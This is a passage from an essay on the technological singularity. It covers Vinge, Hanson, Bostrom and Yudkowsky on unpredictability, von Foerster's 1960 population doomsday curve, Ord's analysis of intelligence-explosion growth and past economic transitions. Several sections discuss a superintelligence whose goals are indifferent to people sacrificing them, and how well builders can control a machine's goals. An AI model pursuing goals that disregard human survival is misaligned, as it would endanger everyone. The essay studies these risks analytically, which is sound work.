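The Swedish futurist Anders Sandberg distinguished three ideas of the singularity, which the writer Damien Broderick passed on to the symposium. In a *transcension*, people turn into something completely different and unknowable. An *inflexion point* is when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. A *prediction horizon* is a date after which the world becomes too strange for people today to understand. Only the idea of a transcension implies that something extraordinary has happened to humanity, while a prediction horizon could simply reflect the observer's ignorance. Sandberg thought transcension was the most dangerous of the three ideas because it makes people feel helpless and lets them end a discussion by saying that nobody can know, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God.

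Vinge partly retreated, restating his position as two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and the second was that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He still leaned towards the stronger claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He had also come to find a less extreme picture more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person and draws on extraordinarily good intuition. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, thought companies already worked rather like this, with a human chief executive making decisions based on more information-processing than any one person could do.

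In *Singularity*, a message about Vinge's claims on timing, Hanson (1998) replied that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, though Vinge still liked the word for some reason. Vinge was still using it after he retired from teaching, when he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it.

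Vinge is the person most closely associated with unpredictability, but he did not think it implied catastrophe. He told the novelist David Brin that his singularity was a limited notion, and that unfortunately it did "not preclude" the destruction of humanity as a side effect. He treated self-destruction as a separate scenario, which weapons of mass destruction could bring about without any superhuman machine.

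### Why not call it a horizon?

Michael Lorrey, a member of the email list, suggested that the singularity was really a horizon that people would never reach, because it would retreat as they became more intelligent and saw further ahead. In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge (1998) agreed that people who became greater than human would see it that way. But he preferred the term "singularity", partly because of the size of the change. He thought the human mind had always been flexible enough to cope with crossing earlier technological horizons, but he expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human.

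He also objected that "horizon" suggests a single traveller who remains the same person throughout the journey. An embryo that becomes a child has not simply travelled further and seen more of the landscape, though one could call the child an enhanced embryo. The image would fit superhuman minds even less well, because he expected them to split and merge.

He told Kelly that the endless growth an immortal mind would need was "beginning to sound like death again", and Kelly replied that it sounded like birth.

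The two men agreed about what would happen to the mind but disagreed about whether to count it as a loss. A perfect forecast would not have settled their disagreement, because deciding whether an outcome is a catastrophe requires judging what is worth keeping as well as knowing what will happen.

### How to foresee a win without foreseeing the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he cannot predict the chess moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, or distinguish them from those of a weaker grandmaster. In any position, he would guess that either player will make the best move he himself can find. His belief that Kasparov is stronger therefore does not change his prediction of the next move, but it does change his prediction of the result. If the two play each other, he expects Kasparov to win.

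Suppose you can guess one in five of a champion's moves, and the champion makes forty moves in a game. Your chance of guessing them all is 0.2^40, or about one in 10^28, but you can still be 99 per cent sure that the champion will beat you.

*What is Vingean uncertainty?* contrasts the champion with an opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable to you. You might be just as unsure of this opponent's next move as of the champion's, but you would have no reason to expect the moves to turn out surprisingly good, and the game could go either way. You expect different results because you know something about how each opponent chooses.

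Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its exact moves without being superhuman players themselves, but they knew it would try to win. Arbital uses the term for this combination of less confidence about a mind's actions and more confidence about where they will lead.

To make such a forecast, you have to know the player's goal and know that the player is good enough to achieve it. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it. If a brilliant player sat down at the board for some unknown purpose, you could be confident that the pieces would end up where the player wanted them, but you would not know whether that meant checkmate or a pretty pattern.

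The same applies to a superintelligence. If people know whether its goal is to help them flourish or to kill them, they know what outcome to expect, even if they cannot follow its methods. A machine may also have a goal that has nothing to do with people. It could then sacrifice them without hostility if they were in the way, as a chess program gives up pieces to reach checkmate. In his 1998 comments, Bostrom saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole aim was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build it.

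Two of the participants in 1998, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, both expected enormously powerful machines but already disagreed about what the machines would do with that power. Yudkowsky, then much more optimistic than he later became, wrote that he did not know whether the singularity would improve people or take them apart for spare atoms. He still thought it would be good, because superintelligent minds would be better at working out what is good and more likely to act on it. Bostrom thought it a mistake to expect a mind to rebel in favour of some "worthy" goal as soon as it became clever enough. He expected it to keep the values its makers gave it, and to end up with unintended ones only if they made a serious mistake.

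Anyone confident that a superintelligence will kill everyone cannot consistently accept the strict form of the event horizon thesis, which holds that nothing after the singularity is knowable. If that thesis is true, a forecast of disaster is as unjustified as a forecast of paradise.

### Uncertainty is not a measure of danger

A more predictable future can be more dangerous than a less predictable one. One can measure uncertainty in bits, where a bit is the uncertainty removed by answering a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A future with *N* equally likely outcomes has log₂ *N* bits of uncertainty. If a future has a thousand equally likely outcomes and ten are disasters, the uncertainty is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, and the risk of disaster is 1 per cent. If it has only two equally likely outcomes and one is a disaster, the uncertainty is 1 bit, but the risk is 50 per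 cent, which is fifty times as high.

The number of bits does not depend on which outcomes are disasters. If 990 of the thousand outcomes are disasters, the uncertainty is still about 10 bits, but the risk of disaster is 99 per cent.

Unpredictability makes disasters harder to prevent, because people cannot prepare for what they do not foresee. Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that with enough warning people could prevent nine such disasters out of ten. Warning would cut the risk to 1 per cent, so without it the disaster is ten times as likely. But the loss of warning adds risk only if there is already a danger.

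Unpredictability would harm some institutions more directly. A pension fund may take contributions from a worker of 25 and pay her from the age of 70, so it has to make assumptions about investment returns and lifespans decades ahead. It does not need to know when each member will die, because it can estimate averages. If nobody had grounds to prefer one estimate to another, the fund could not work out how much to collect. Pension funds might then end as a social form even if their members lived long and comfortable lives. Unpredictability is therefore a better reason to expect the end of some social forms than to expect a catastrophe.

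### Are most possible worlds deadly?

The best argument that unpredictability implies catastrophe is that people could survive in only a tiny share of possible worlds. They need air with the right amount of oxygen, a narrow range of temperatures, food, water and much else. Suppose there are twenty such conditions, and each holds in half of all possible arrangements of the world, independently of the others. Then only one arrangement in 2^20, or roughly one in a million, satisfies them all. The share is smaller still if we include what people need for a life worth living, such as freedom and company. On this argument, if nobody knows how a superintelligence will change the world, it will almost certainly make the world uninhabitable for people.

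The obvious objection is that there is no neutral way to count possibilities. Suppose you know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If you treat all lengths as equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side of 1 centimetre or less is one half. But if you treat all volumes as equally likely, the chance is one eighth, because a cube with a side of 1 centimetre has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre and the largest cube has a volume of 8. You have no reason to prefer one assumption to the other.

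The future poses the same problem on a larger scale, because the odds depend largely on how someone lists the possibilities. Someone who counts arrangements of atoms will find that nearly all of them are deadly, while someone who lists only "people survive" and "people do not survive" will get 50 per cent. Near the end of the discussion among Finney and colleagues, Mitchell Porter joked that he had found out what would happen at the singularity by listing possibilities and flipping a coin. He said he could confirm that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible, but was still uncertain whether it would leave people alone.

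*Should you go with your best guess?* considers the possibility that some questions have no determinate probability because the considerations conflict and nothing settles how to weigh them. Choosing one exact number may then be arbitrary, and a person could decline to say whether disaster is more likely than not, less likely than not, or equally likely either way. But the paper warns that people who suspend judgement in this way may be clueless about how their decisions affect the long-term future. This is close to Bostrom's complaint that strict unknowability leaves no reason to try to steer the outcome.

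A lack of knowledge does not constrain the true risk, which could be one in a million, one in a hundred or nine in ten, so it provides no reassurance. It also does not make an estimate below 10 per cent overconfident, as a more cautious person might claim after giving up the one-in-a-million figure. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* rejects the kind of reasoning behind that claim.

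Defenders of the argument can reply that they do not need a neutral way of counting outcomes, because they know something about the process that produces them. In the cube factory, someone could look at the machine. If its operator sets the length with a dial and is equally likely to choose any setting, the right answer is one half. Biologists can say that random mutations damage a working gene far more often than they improve it, without agreeing on how to count all possible genes, because they can observe how mutations occur. In the same way, a machine that is powerful enough to rearrange the world, and indifferent to people, has no reason to preserve all the conditions they need, so it is dangerous under any sensible way of counting.

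This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on knowledge about the machine. The argument also needs a reason why the machine would disturb the conditions for human life, since the Earth already meets them and a small change will usually leave them in place. Nielsen observed in 1998 that humans and bacteria could both be called the dominant species on Earth, and that superintelligent machines might likewise occupy a niche people do not use. Vinge agreed that such machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, but worried that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in human territory.

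Let *g* be the chance that the builders succeed in giving the machine goals that protect people, and let *h* be the chance that people avoid disaster if the builders fail. If success guarantees a good outcome, the risk of disaster is (1 − *g*)(1 − *h*). Suppose counting arrangements were legitimate after all and made *h* one in a million. The risk would then be almost exactly 1 − *g*, which is 1 per cent if the builders succeed 99 times in 100, and 50 per cent if they succeed half the time. If *h* is instead one half, because the machines might well settle elsewhere, those risks fall to 0.5 and 25 per cent. The scarcity of habitable worlds helps us estimate only *h*, while estimating *g* requires knowing how well engineers can control a machine's goals.

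## What does a singularity in a growth equation mean?

Someone might be able to calculate the date of a singularity even if nobody could know what the world would be like afterward. Several researchers have fitted equations to long records of population or economic output and found that the fitted equation gives an infinite value in a particular year. Mathematicians call such a point a *finite-time singularity*. There will never be infinitely many people or dollars, so the year must stand for something else.

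### How a quantity becomes infinite on a date

Many of these equations have the same form:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here *A* is the quantity that grows, such as the number of people, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. The constant *k* sets the general pace. The exponent *r* determines how strongly the size of *A* affects its growth.

If *r* is 1, growth is exponential: it is proportional to size, as with savings at a fixed rate of interest. With *k* = 0.1 a year and *A* = 1 at the start, *A* doubles about every seven years and reaches about 2.7 after ten. It grows forever but is finite at any given time.

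If *r* is 2, doubling *A* makes it grow four times as fast. With the same *k* and the same starting value, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), where *t* is the number of years. The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. *A* is 10 after 9 years, 100 after 9.9 years and infinite at year 10. This is called hyperbolic growth because the curve is a hyperbola.

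Every value of *r* above 1 leads to an infinity, but the date depends heavily on *r*. If *A* starts at 1, the infinity comes after 1/(k(r − 1)) years. With *k* still at 0.1, that is 20 years when *r* is 1.5 and 1,000 years when *r* is 1.01. A researcher who measured *r* as 1.01, give or take 0.02, could not tell whether there was a singularity.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field believes the infinity will happen. Researchers typically expect the equation to stop matching reality before then. Physicists often treat an infinity in a model similarly, as a sign that the model breaks down there and that something it leaves out must determine what happens.

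### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

The most famous of these dates came from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), an article in Science by three members of the University of Illinois electrical engineering department. Other species, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, multiply until they crowd one another, and then their numbers level off. *Doomsday* argues that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, and that a large enough coalition is like a single player in a game against nature. More people could therefore make life safer for everyone, so the growth rate would rise with population instead of falling.

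To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7 per cent on average. In terms of the general equation, *r* is about 2, as in the worked example. On this curve, the population always doubles in about half the time that remains before the infinity.

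The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The exact day, 13 November, was partly a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" concluded that its authors' great-great-grandchildren would not starve, because technology had always kept up with population growth. "They will be squeezed to death." In the paper's formula, this happens only shortly before the population becomes infinite. One day before that point, there would be about 62 trillion people, or one for every two square metres of land. An hour before, there would be about ten people on every square metre.

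They proposed to prevent it with a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult.

Demographers disliked the article. Harold Dorn wrote in Science two years later that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), critics also pointed out that the population cannot double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. The formula's doubling time falls below nine months in the spring of 2025, when it gives a population of about 120 billion. The critics had therefore shown that the curve must fail by then, but not that it would fail soon.

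In fact it did well for three decades. This table compares the formula with rounded estimates of the actual population, in billions:

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

Nautilus quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who wrote in Science in October 2026 that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections" in the 1960s and 1970s. In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern writes that the population began to fall behind the hyperbolic curve around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has the population still ahead of the curve in 1994. The disagreement hardly matters, because the two were almost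 equal then.

The annual growth rate had stopped rising much earlier. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts its peak at about 2.3 per cent, in 1963. The formula required only about 1.6 per cent that year, so the population moved ahead of the predicted total. By 1993 the formula required 2.9 per cent, and actual growth was about half that. Anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the equation still worked thirty years after the growth rate began to fall. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

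The cause was the *demographic transition*, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates fall first, so the population grows very fast until parents have fewer children. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026), a report by Czech public television, lists the usual explanations for smaller families: family planning, better contraception, more education for women, the expense of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality, which meant parents no longer needed many births to be sure some children would survive. dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* reports a fall from four children per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now.

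The world birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is the cut that "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" called for. It fell mostly through the decisions of individual families, without the "peoplo-stat" the paper proposed for controlling population. The paper's equation could not have predicted this because it had no term for what parents want. It assumed that whatever made people safer and more productive would also make them more numerous, as had been true for most of the previous two thousand years.

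### What people wrote when the day came

Most coverage in mid-November 2026 treated the date as a curiosity. An exception was an essay for The Conversation by the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, which Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) covered in Arabic on the day itself. Woolhouse regards the 1960 article as a cautionary tale. He says that von Foerster deliberately chose an equation that had to end in a doomsday, and that any model's structure determines in advance what results it can give.

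Von Foerster and his colleagues chose an equation in which the growth rate rises with population, and any such rise of the kind they allowed produces an infinity. The data determined only when it would occur. If growth over the two thousand years had been close to exponential, the fit would have put the infinity much further away.

Woolhouse also blames the population forecasts of that period for harm done in the 1970s, when international agencies made food aid conditional on birth control and there were programmes of forced sterilisation in South Asia. The 1960 article was one of many such forecasts, and he does not claim that it alone caused these policies. But The Week reports that a witness from the chemical industry cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as an argument for pesticides. This was a small example of what Jedlička calls a social singularity, in which people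 change their behaviour because they expect a break that may never come.

In one sense, the infinity was a sign of a change of regime. Someone who concluded in 1960 that the old pattern of growth could not continue past about 2026 would have been right. But they would have been wrong to expect the change only in 2026, since the growth rate began to fall in 1963, and wrong to conclude that the change would be a disaster. The formula alone could not have shown whether the cause would be famine, compulsory sterilisation, or a billion couples deciding that two children were enough.

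According to Nautilus, Birchenall's explanation is that von Foerster mistook the demographic conditions of his own time for permanent ones. He adds that an observer in 200 BC who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. On this view, growth has followed several patterns, and a curve fitted to one gives no information about the next. Hanson also divides history into separate growth modes, but his are all exponential.

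The pattern that replaced the hyperbola may already be ending too. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who estimate that women now have at most 2.19 children on average. Keeping the population steady requires 2.20, but the difference is within the margin of error. If the trend continues, they expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, whereas the United Nations expects a peak of 10.29 billion in 2084.

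One social form this affects is the state pension. Many state pensions pay today's pensioners out of today's wages, so they depend on having enough workers for each pensioner. As dpa-AFX notes, that ratio falls sharply in ageing societies, which puts pensions and health systems under great financial pressure. The end of hyperbolic growth was not a catastrophe, but it is gradually removing a condition these pensions rely on.

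### Other records, other dates

Later researchers tried to explain the hyperbola as well as fit it. In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer used population estimates going back a million years and, as Ord summarises it, found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population. A growth rate proportional to *A* means that dA/dt is proportional to A², so *r* is again 2. Kremer's explanation was that more people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea. In a poor society, better technology feeds more people, who have still more ideas.

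He also looked for evidence that did not depend on the shape of one curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If population drives technology, the largest region should have been the most advanced when contact resumed and the smallest the least advanced, and he found this pattern. His model also allowed for people to have fewer children once they were rich enough, so it did not have to end in an infinity.

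In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves to world population, economic output and stock-market indices. They found a common singularity around 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as an abrupt transition to a new regime. They dated the peak of population growth to about 1970, some 80 years before their singularity, and took the slowdown since then to mean that the transition had already begun. This reading is more careful than von Foerster's but harder to refute, because a slowdown counts as part of the transition and continued acceleration would count as part of the approach.

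In a paper first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that should already be visible in the economy if information technology were leading to unlimited growth, rather than extending a growth curve. For example, if computers could easily replace workers, the share of income that goes to the owners of capital should rise towards 100 per cent. He ran several such tests, mainly on American data, and most came out negative. The favourable ones, such as a rising capital share, implied that a singularity was roughly a century away. His data end before the present boom in AI.

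In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modeled long-run growth using estimates of the world's economic output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He built random shocks into the growth process itself, so that a good or bad century affects everything after it, whereas earlier models had treated departures from the curve as errors. His median date for output becoming infinite was 2047. He did not take this literally, but thought it showed that the world economy is less stable than most economists assume. He also showed that if growth uses up a natural resource, output in a model of this kind can collapse instead of exploding.

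Since then, neither population nor output has returned to its old curve. Fertility has continued to fall, and in ordinary years the world economy grows by about 3 per cent, more slowly than it did in the 1960s. This may be because Kremer's loop has broken. In richer societies, more people still produce more ideas, and more ideas still produce more wealth, but more wealth no longer leads to more people. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that this break cancelled the singularity, and that AI might restart the loop by turning money into researchers without anyone having to raise children.

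Ord describes how economists have put this idea into equations. In a standard model by Charles Jones, the growth of technology depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which is at most 1 because two teams may duplicate each other's work. Growth also depends on existing technology raised to the power 1 − β, where β is positive because the easy discoveries come first. With a constant number of human researchers, technology does not become infinite in finite time. But suppose AI systems do the research and *A* is their efficiency. A fixed stock of computers then does twice as much research whenever *A* doubles, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.3 and *A* becomes infinite in finite time. If β is 1, *r* is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

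### Growing faster than any exponential without reaching infinity

Ord thinks the equation dA/dt = kA^r makes infinity seem too easy to reach. In this equation, any quantity that eventually outgrows every exponential also becomes infinite at a finite time. He shows that this is peculiar to the equation and not true of rapid growth in general.

Suppose *A* grows at a speed f(A), where f is any function. A small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A), and the sum of these times is how long *A* takes to become infinite. For f(A) = 0.1A², starting from 1, the sum is ten years, as in the first example. For f(A) = 0.1A, the sum is infinite, so *A* grows exponentially but never becomes infinite.

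The function f(A) = 0.1A log(A), using natural logarithms, lies between the two. Starting from about 2.7, *A* reaches about 15 after ten years, 1,600 after twenty and 500 million after thirty. An exponential with the same start and the same *k* would reach only about 55 after thirty years. But the times still add up to infinity, so *A* never becomes infinite. Ord notes that Kurzweil, the person most associated with the technological singularity, preferred a formula of this type. Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

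On a smooth curve, growth like this requires a rather special formula. Ord's more important argument is that real feedback loops proceed in steps rather than smoothly. An AI system cannot use an improvement to its successor until someone has designed, trained and installed that successor. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of the loop the *generation time*. Each generation adds a finite amount to capability, so capability can become infinite by a definite date only if infinitely many generations occur before then, which requires the generation time to approach zero.

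The time each generation takes must also approach zero quickly enough. If successive generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity, however much each generation adds. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is two years, and capability can become infinite in that time even if each generation adds only one unit. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and capability grows without limit over successive generations.

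The critics of 1960 had made a similar argument, that the doubling time could not fall below nine months. Ord's argument would hold even if it could. If each mother had a hundred children at once, and each of her daughters had a thousand, the population would multiply enormously with every generation. But the daughters would still have to grow up before having children of their own, so only finitely many generations could be born before any given date.

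Suppose each generation of AI doubles capability and takes half as long as the last, with the first taking one year. The second column of times shows what happens if no generation can take less than a month.

| Generation | Capability | Finished after, with no floor | Finished after, with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 | 18 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 8 | 21 months | 21 months |
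| 4 | 16 | 22.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 5 | 32 | 23.25 months | 23.5 months |
| 6 | 64 | 23.6 months | 24.5 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 23.98 months | 28.5 months |
| 20 | about 1 million | one minute short of 24 months | 38.5 months |

Without a floor, capability becomes infinite after two years. These points lie exactly on a hyperbola with *r* = 2, so the usual equation would fit them perfectly. With the one-month floor, the first four generations are unchanged, but the fifth takes a month instead of three weeks. From then on capability doubles every month, and after two years it is 32.

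The floor turns a hyperbola into an exponential, but a very steep one, since doubling every month means growing about 4,000-fold in a year. Removing the infinity may make a practical difference of little more than a year, because capability reaches a million times its starting value only 14.5 months later than it would without the floor.

Ord considers such a floor very likely. The loop is more accurately described as several loops of different lengths. AI systems might improve the software tools around a model within seconds, but better training takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. If nothing else changed, the fast loops would soon run out of improvements. He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through phases. At first people do the research and growth is exponential. As AI systems take over, the generation time falls and growth speeds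 up. Then the generation time stops falling, and growth is exponential again but much faster. Finally, capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

People living through the growth would find it hard to tell which kind it was. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Many people would take this for the start of a hyperbola. If the pattern continued, the measure would be e^(0.05t²) after *t* months, which outgrows every exponential but is always finite. Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole future course of the growth, so no finite stretch of data, not even two thousand years of population estimates, can settle the question without an assumption about the formula.

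### An infinity can be an ordinary event in other units

A measure can really become infinite without anything very strange happening. Suppose that a machine gets one task in ten wrong, and that engineers reduce its error rate by one percentage point a month. After nine months it gets one task in a hundred wrong, and after ten months it makes no errors. The average number of tasks between failures is 10 at the start, 100 after nine months, 1,000 after 9.9 months and infinite after ten. This is the same hyperbola as in the first example, with months instead of years and ten times the height. But the percentage of correct answers rises in a straight line from 90 to 100.

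Ord compares this to a *coordinate singularity* in physics, an infinity that comes from the way of measuring and disappears under a different one. He applies the comparison to the time horizon, the research organisation METR's estimate of the longest tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system did that kind of task with perfect reliability, but the system might still be poor at learning from experience or thinking of anything new.

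For the same reason, a singularity in computing efficiency need not be a singularity in intelligence. Ord observes that much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Where no such check exists, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power. For example, a legislature could have a machine that instantly proved any provable theorem and still have no reliable way to test whether the machine's advice on pensions was good.

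### What the equation leaves open

If a quantity cannot be infinite, a model that predicts it will become infinite must fail before the predicted date. But exponential models must fail too. If the population grew by 2 per cent a year, people would together weigh more than the Earth in about 1,500 years. A hyperbolic model only has to fail sooner, and actual growth can depart from it long before the predicted date, as population growth did in 1963.

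The equation does not determine what happens once growth stops following it. Growth could level off, settle into a fast exponential, or collapse, and the curve up to that point could be the same in all three cases. Predicting the outcome requires knowing which limit growth will reach first, which might be a shortage of chips, a minimum training time, an exhausted resource or a decision to stop.

A singularity in a growth equation also does not determine whether the result is harmful. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, argues that the economy entered a growth spiral around 1700 and that this began the terminal phase of human existence. He bases this conclusion on an analogy with how cancers develop and a theory about how many improbable steps the evolution of intelligent life required. The spiral alone does not support it, because *A* would be the same whether growth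 that outpaces every exponential consisted of better medicines or better weapons.

Growth can outpace institutions even when its equation has no singularity. Ord points out that AI could speed up research tenfold without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring what used to be a decade of progress, and a parliament that needs three years to pass a law would fall behind by what used to be thirty years of progress.

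## What did earlier transitions do to societies?

Economic growth has outpaced institutions before. At least twice in the last 10,000 years the human economy sped up markedly, as Roodman observed in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), and hardly anybody foresaw it. Historians later called these the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Humanity survived both and grew far more numerous, so neither was an existential catastrophe. But both ended ways of life that had lasted for thousands of years, and many people who lived through them were worse off.

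### Foraging, farming and industry

Von Foerster's equation treats history as one long acceleration. Hanson divides it into periods of steady growth separated by jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), he calls each period a growth mode and estimates three of them:

| Mode | World output doubles every | Begins to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
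| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

A woman who lived to seventy in the farming era would have seen world output grow by about 5 per cent. At the pace of the late twentieth century, when output doubled roughly every 15 years, it would have grown 25-fold.

Farming made growth about 246 times faster, and industry made it another 144 times faster. Hanson adds an earlier ratio from biology, where the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. The foraging economy grew about 152 times as fast. If the next mode speeds up growth by one of these three ratios, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, an estimate Hanson called "remarkably precise".

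The precision is misleading. Hanson fitted his model to 54 estimates of world output, but only two of them are earlier than 10,000 BC, and the economic historian Brad DeLong based most of the older figures on guesses about population. The forecast uses only the three ratios, and one of them depends on brain size, which Hanson admits is not obviously a measure of output, so only two real transitions are left.

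The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of formula. Hanson tried a simpler model that adds the modes together, and it fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. But it needed an extra mode that he found hard to interpret, and it put the next doubling time anywhere from about 18 days to four years. Output actually grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. When he gave both models only the data up to 1900, the simpler one predicted 35-fold growth for the century, and the one he prefers predicted 22-fold.

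The preferred model has also done poorly since then. In its formula, growth when industry overtakes farming is the average of the two modes' rates, which comes to almost 6 per cent a year around 2020. The world economy has been growing at about half that rate.

Hanson later gave a wider range in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He supposed that an economy doubling every 15 years would speed up 60 to 250 times, and concluded that it would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months. In the abstract of a later version of his paper, Hanson wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

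Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to ask whether a faster growth mode might follow. Roodman's model has no modes. On his graph with logarithmic scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as gentle waves along a line. If he is right, there were no separate transitions, and so no ratios to extrapolate. A participant in the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had fitted such a model himself, thought the data were so bad that complex mathematics might be no better than informal discussion.

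Hanson's model is more helpful on what happens to an old way of life when a new one arrives. Let *x* be what the old mode would produce alone and *y* what the new one would. Together they produce

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If *x* and *y* are both 100 and *a* is 1, the total is 200, and the modes neither help nor hinder each other. Hanson estimates *a* at 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, which gives a total of 133, because farmers and foragers compete for the same land and labour. When *a* is below 1, the total is more than the sum, so a value of 0.5 would give 400. Hanson's estimate for industry is 0.094. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better tools for farms. So farming tended to end foraging wherever it spread, while industry changed farming but still depended on it. An AI economy could follow either pattern, depending on whether it relies on what people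 produce or mainly competes with them for land and energy.

### The singularity that ended in 1918

In a half-serious blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (Shalizi, 2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that the singularity had already happened and was over by the end of 1918. "We call it 'the industrial revolution'", he wrote, or the long nineteenth century. He found all the usual features of a singularity in that period. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses could not make reliable long-range forecasts. Life changed in a profoundly disorienting way, old limits of space and time disappeared, and humans and machines became entangled. Markets and modern bureaucracies were vast inhuman systems that processed information and kept expanding.

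DeLong takes up Shalizi's idea and adds that our ancestors would hardly recognise the pattern of a modern working day, even in the oldest professions.

Shalizi has a strong case by the wording of Ulam's memoir, because human affairs as an English villager of 1750 knew them did not continue. His case is weaker by the standard of Good and Vinge, for whom the essential event is the arrival of a mind greater than any human one. Shalizi concedes that markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". They also depend on the people who make them up. A ministry stops if all its clerks leave, whereas an ultraintelligent machine might keep working without its builders. The industrial revolution shows that social forms can end while humanity flourishes, but it does not show what happens when the new system can do without people.

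Britain offers some examples of what went and what came:

| Before | What happened | After |
|---|---|---|
| Families spun and wove at home | Factory machines undercut them | Wage work in mills |
| Magistrates could set wages, and many trades required an apprenticeship | Parliament repealed the rules in 1813 and 1814 | Employers and workers settled pay between themselves |
| Parishes topped up low wages | Parliament tried to stop them in 1834 | Workhouses, and from 1911 national insurance |
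| Ordinary business partners risked everything they owned | Parliament made limited liability generally available in 1855 | Large companies with many shareholders |

Only the first of these forms was exhausted, meaning it failed while the people in it still wanted it. Parliament abolished or replaced the others.

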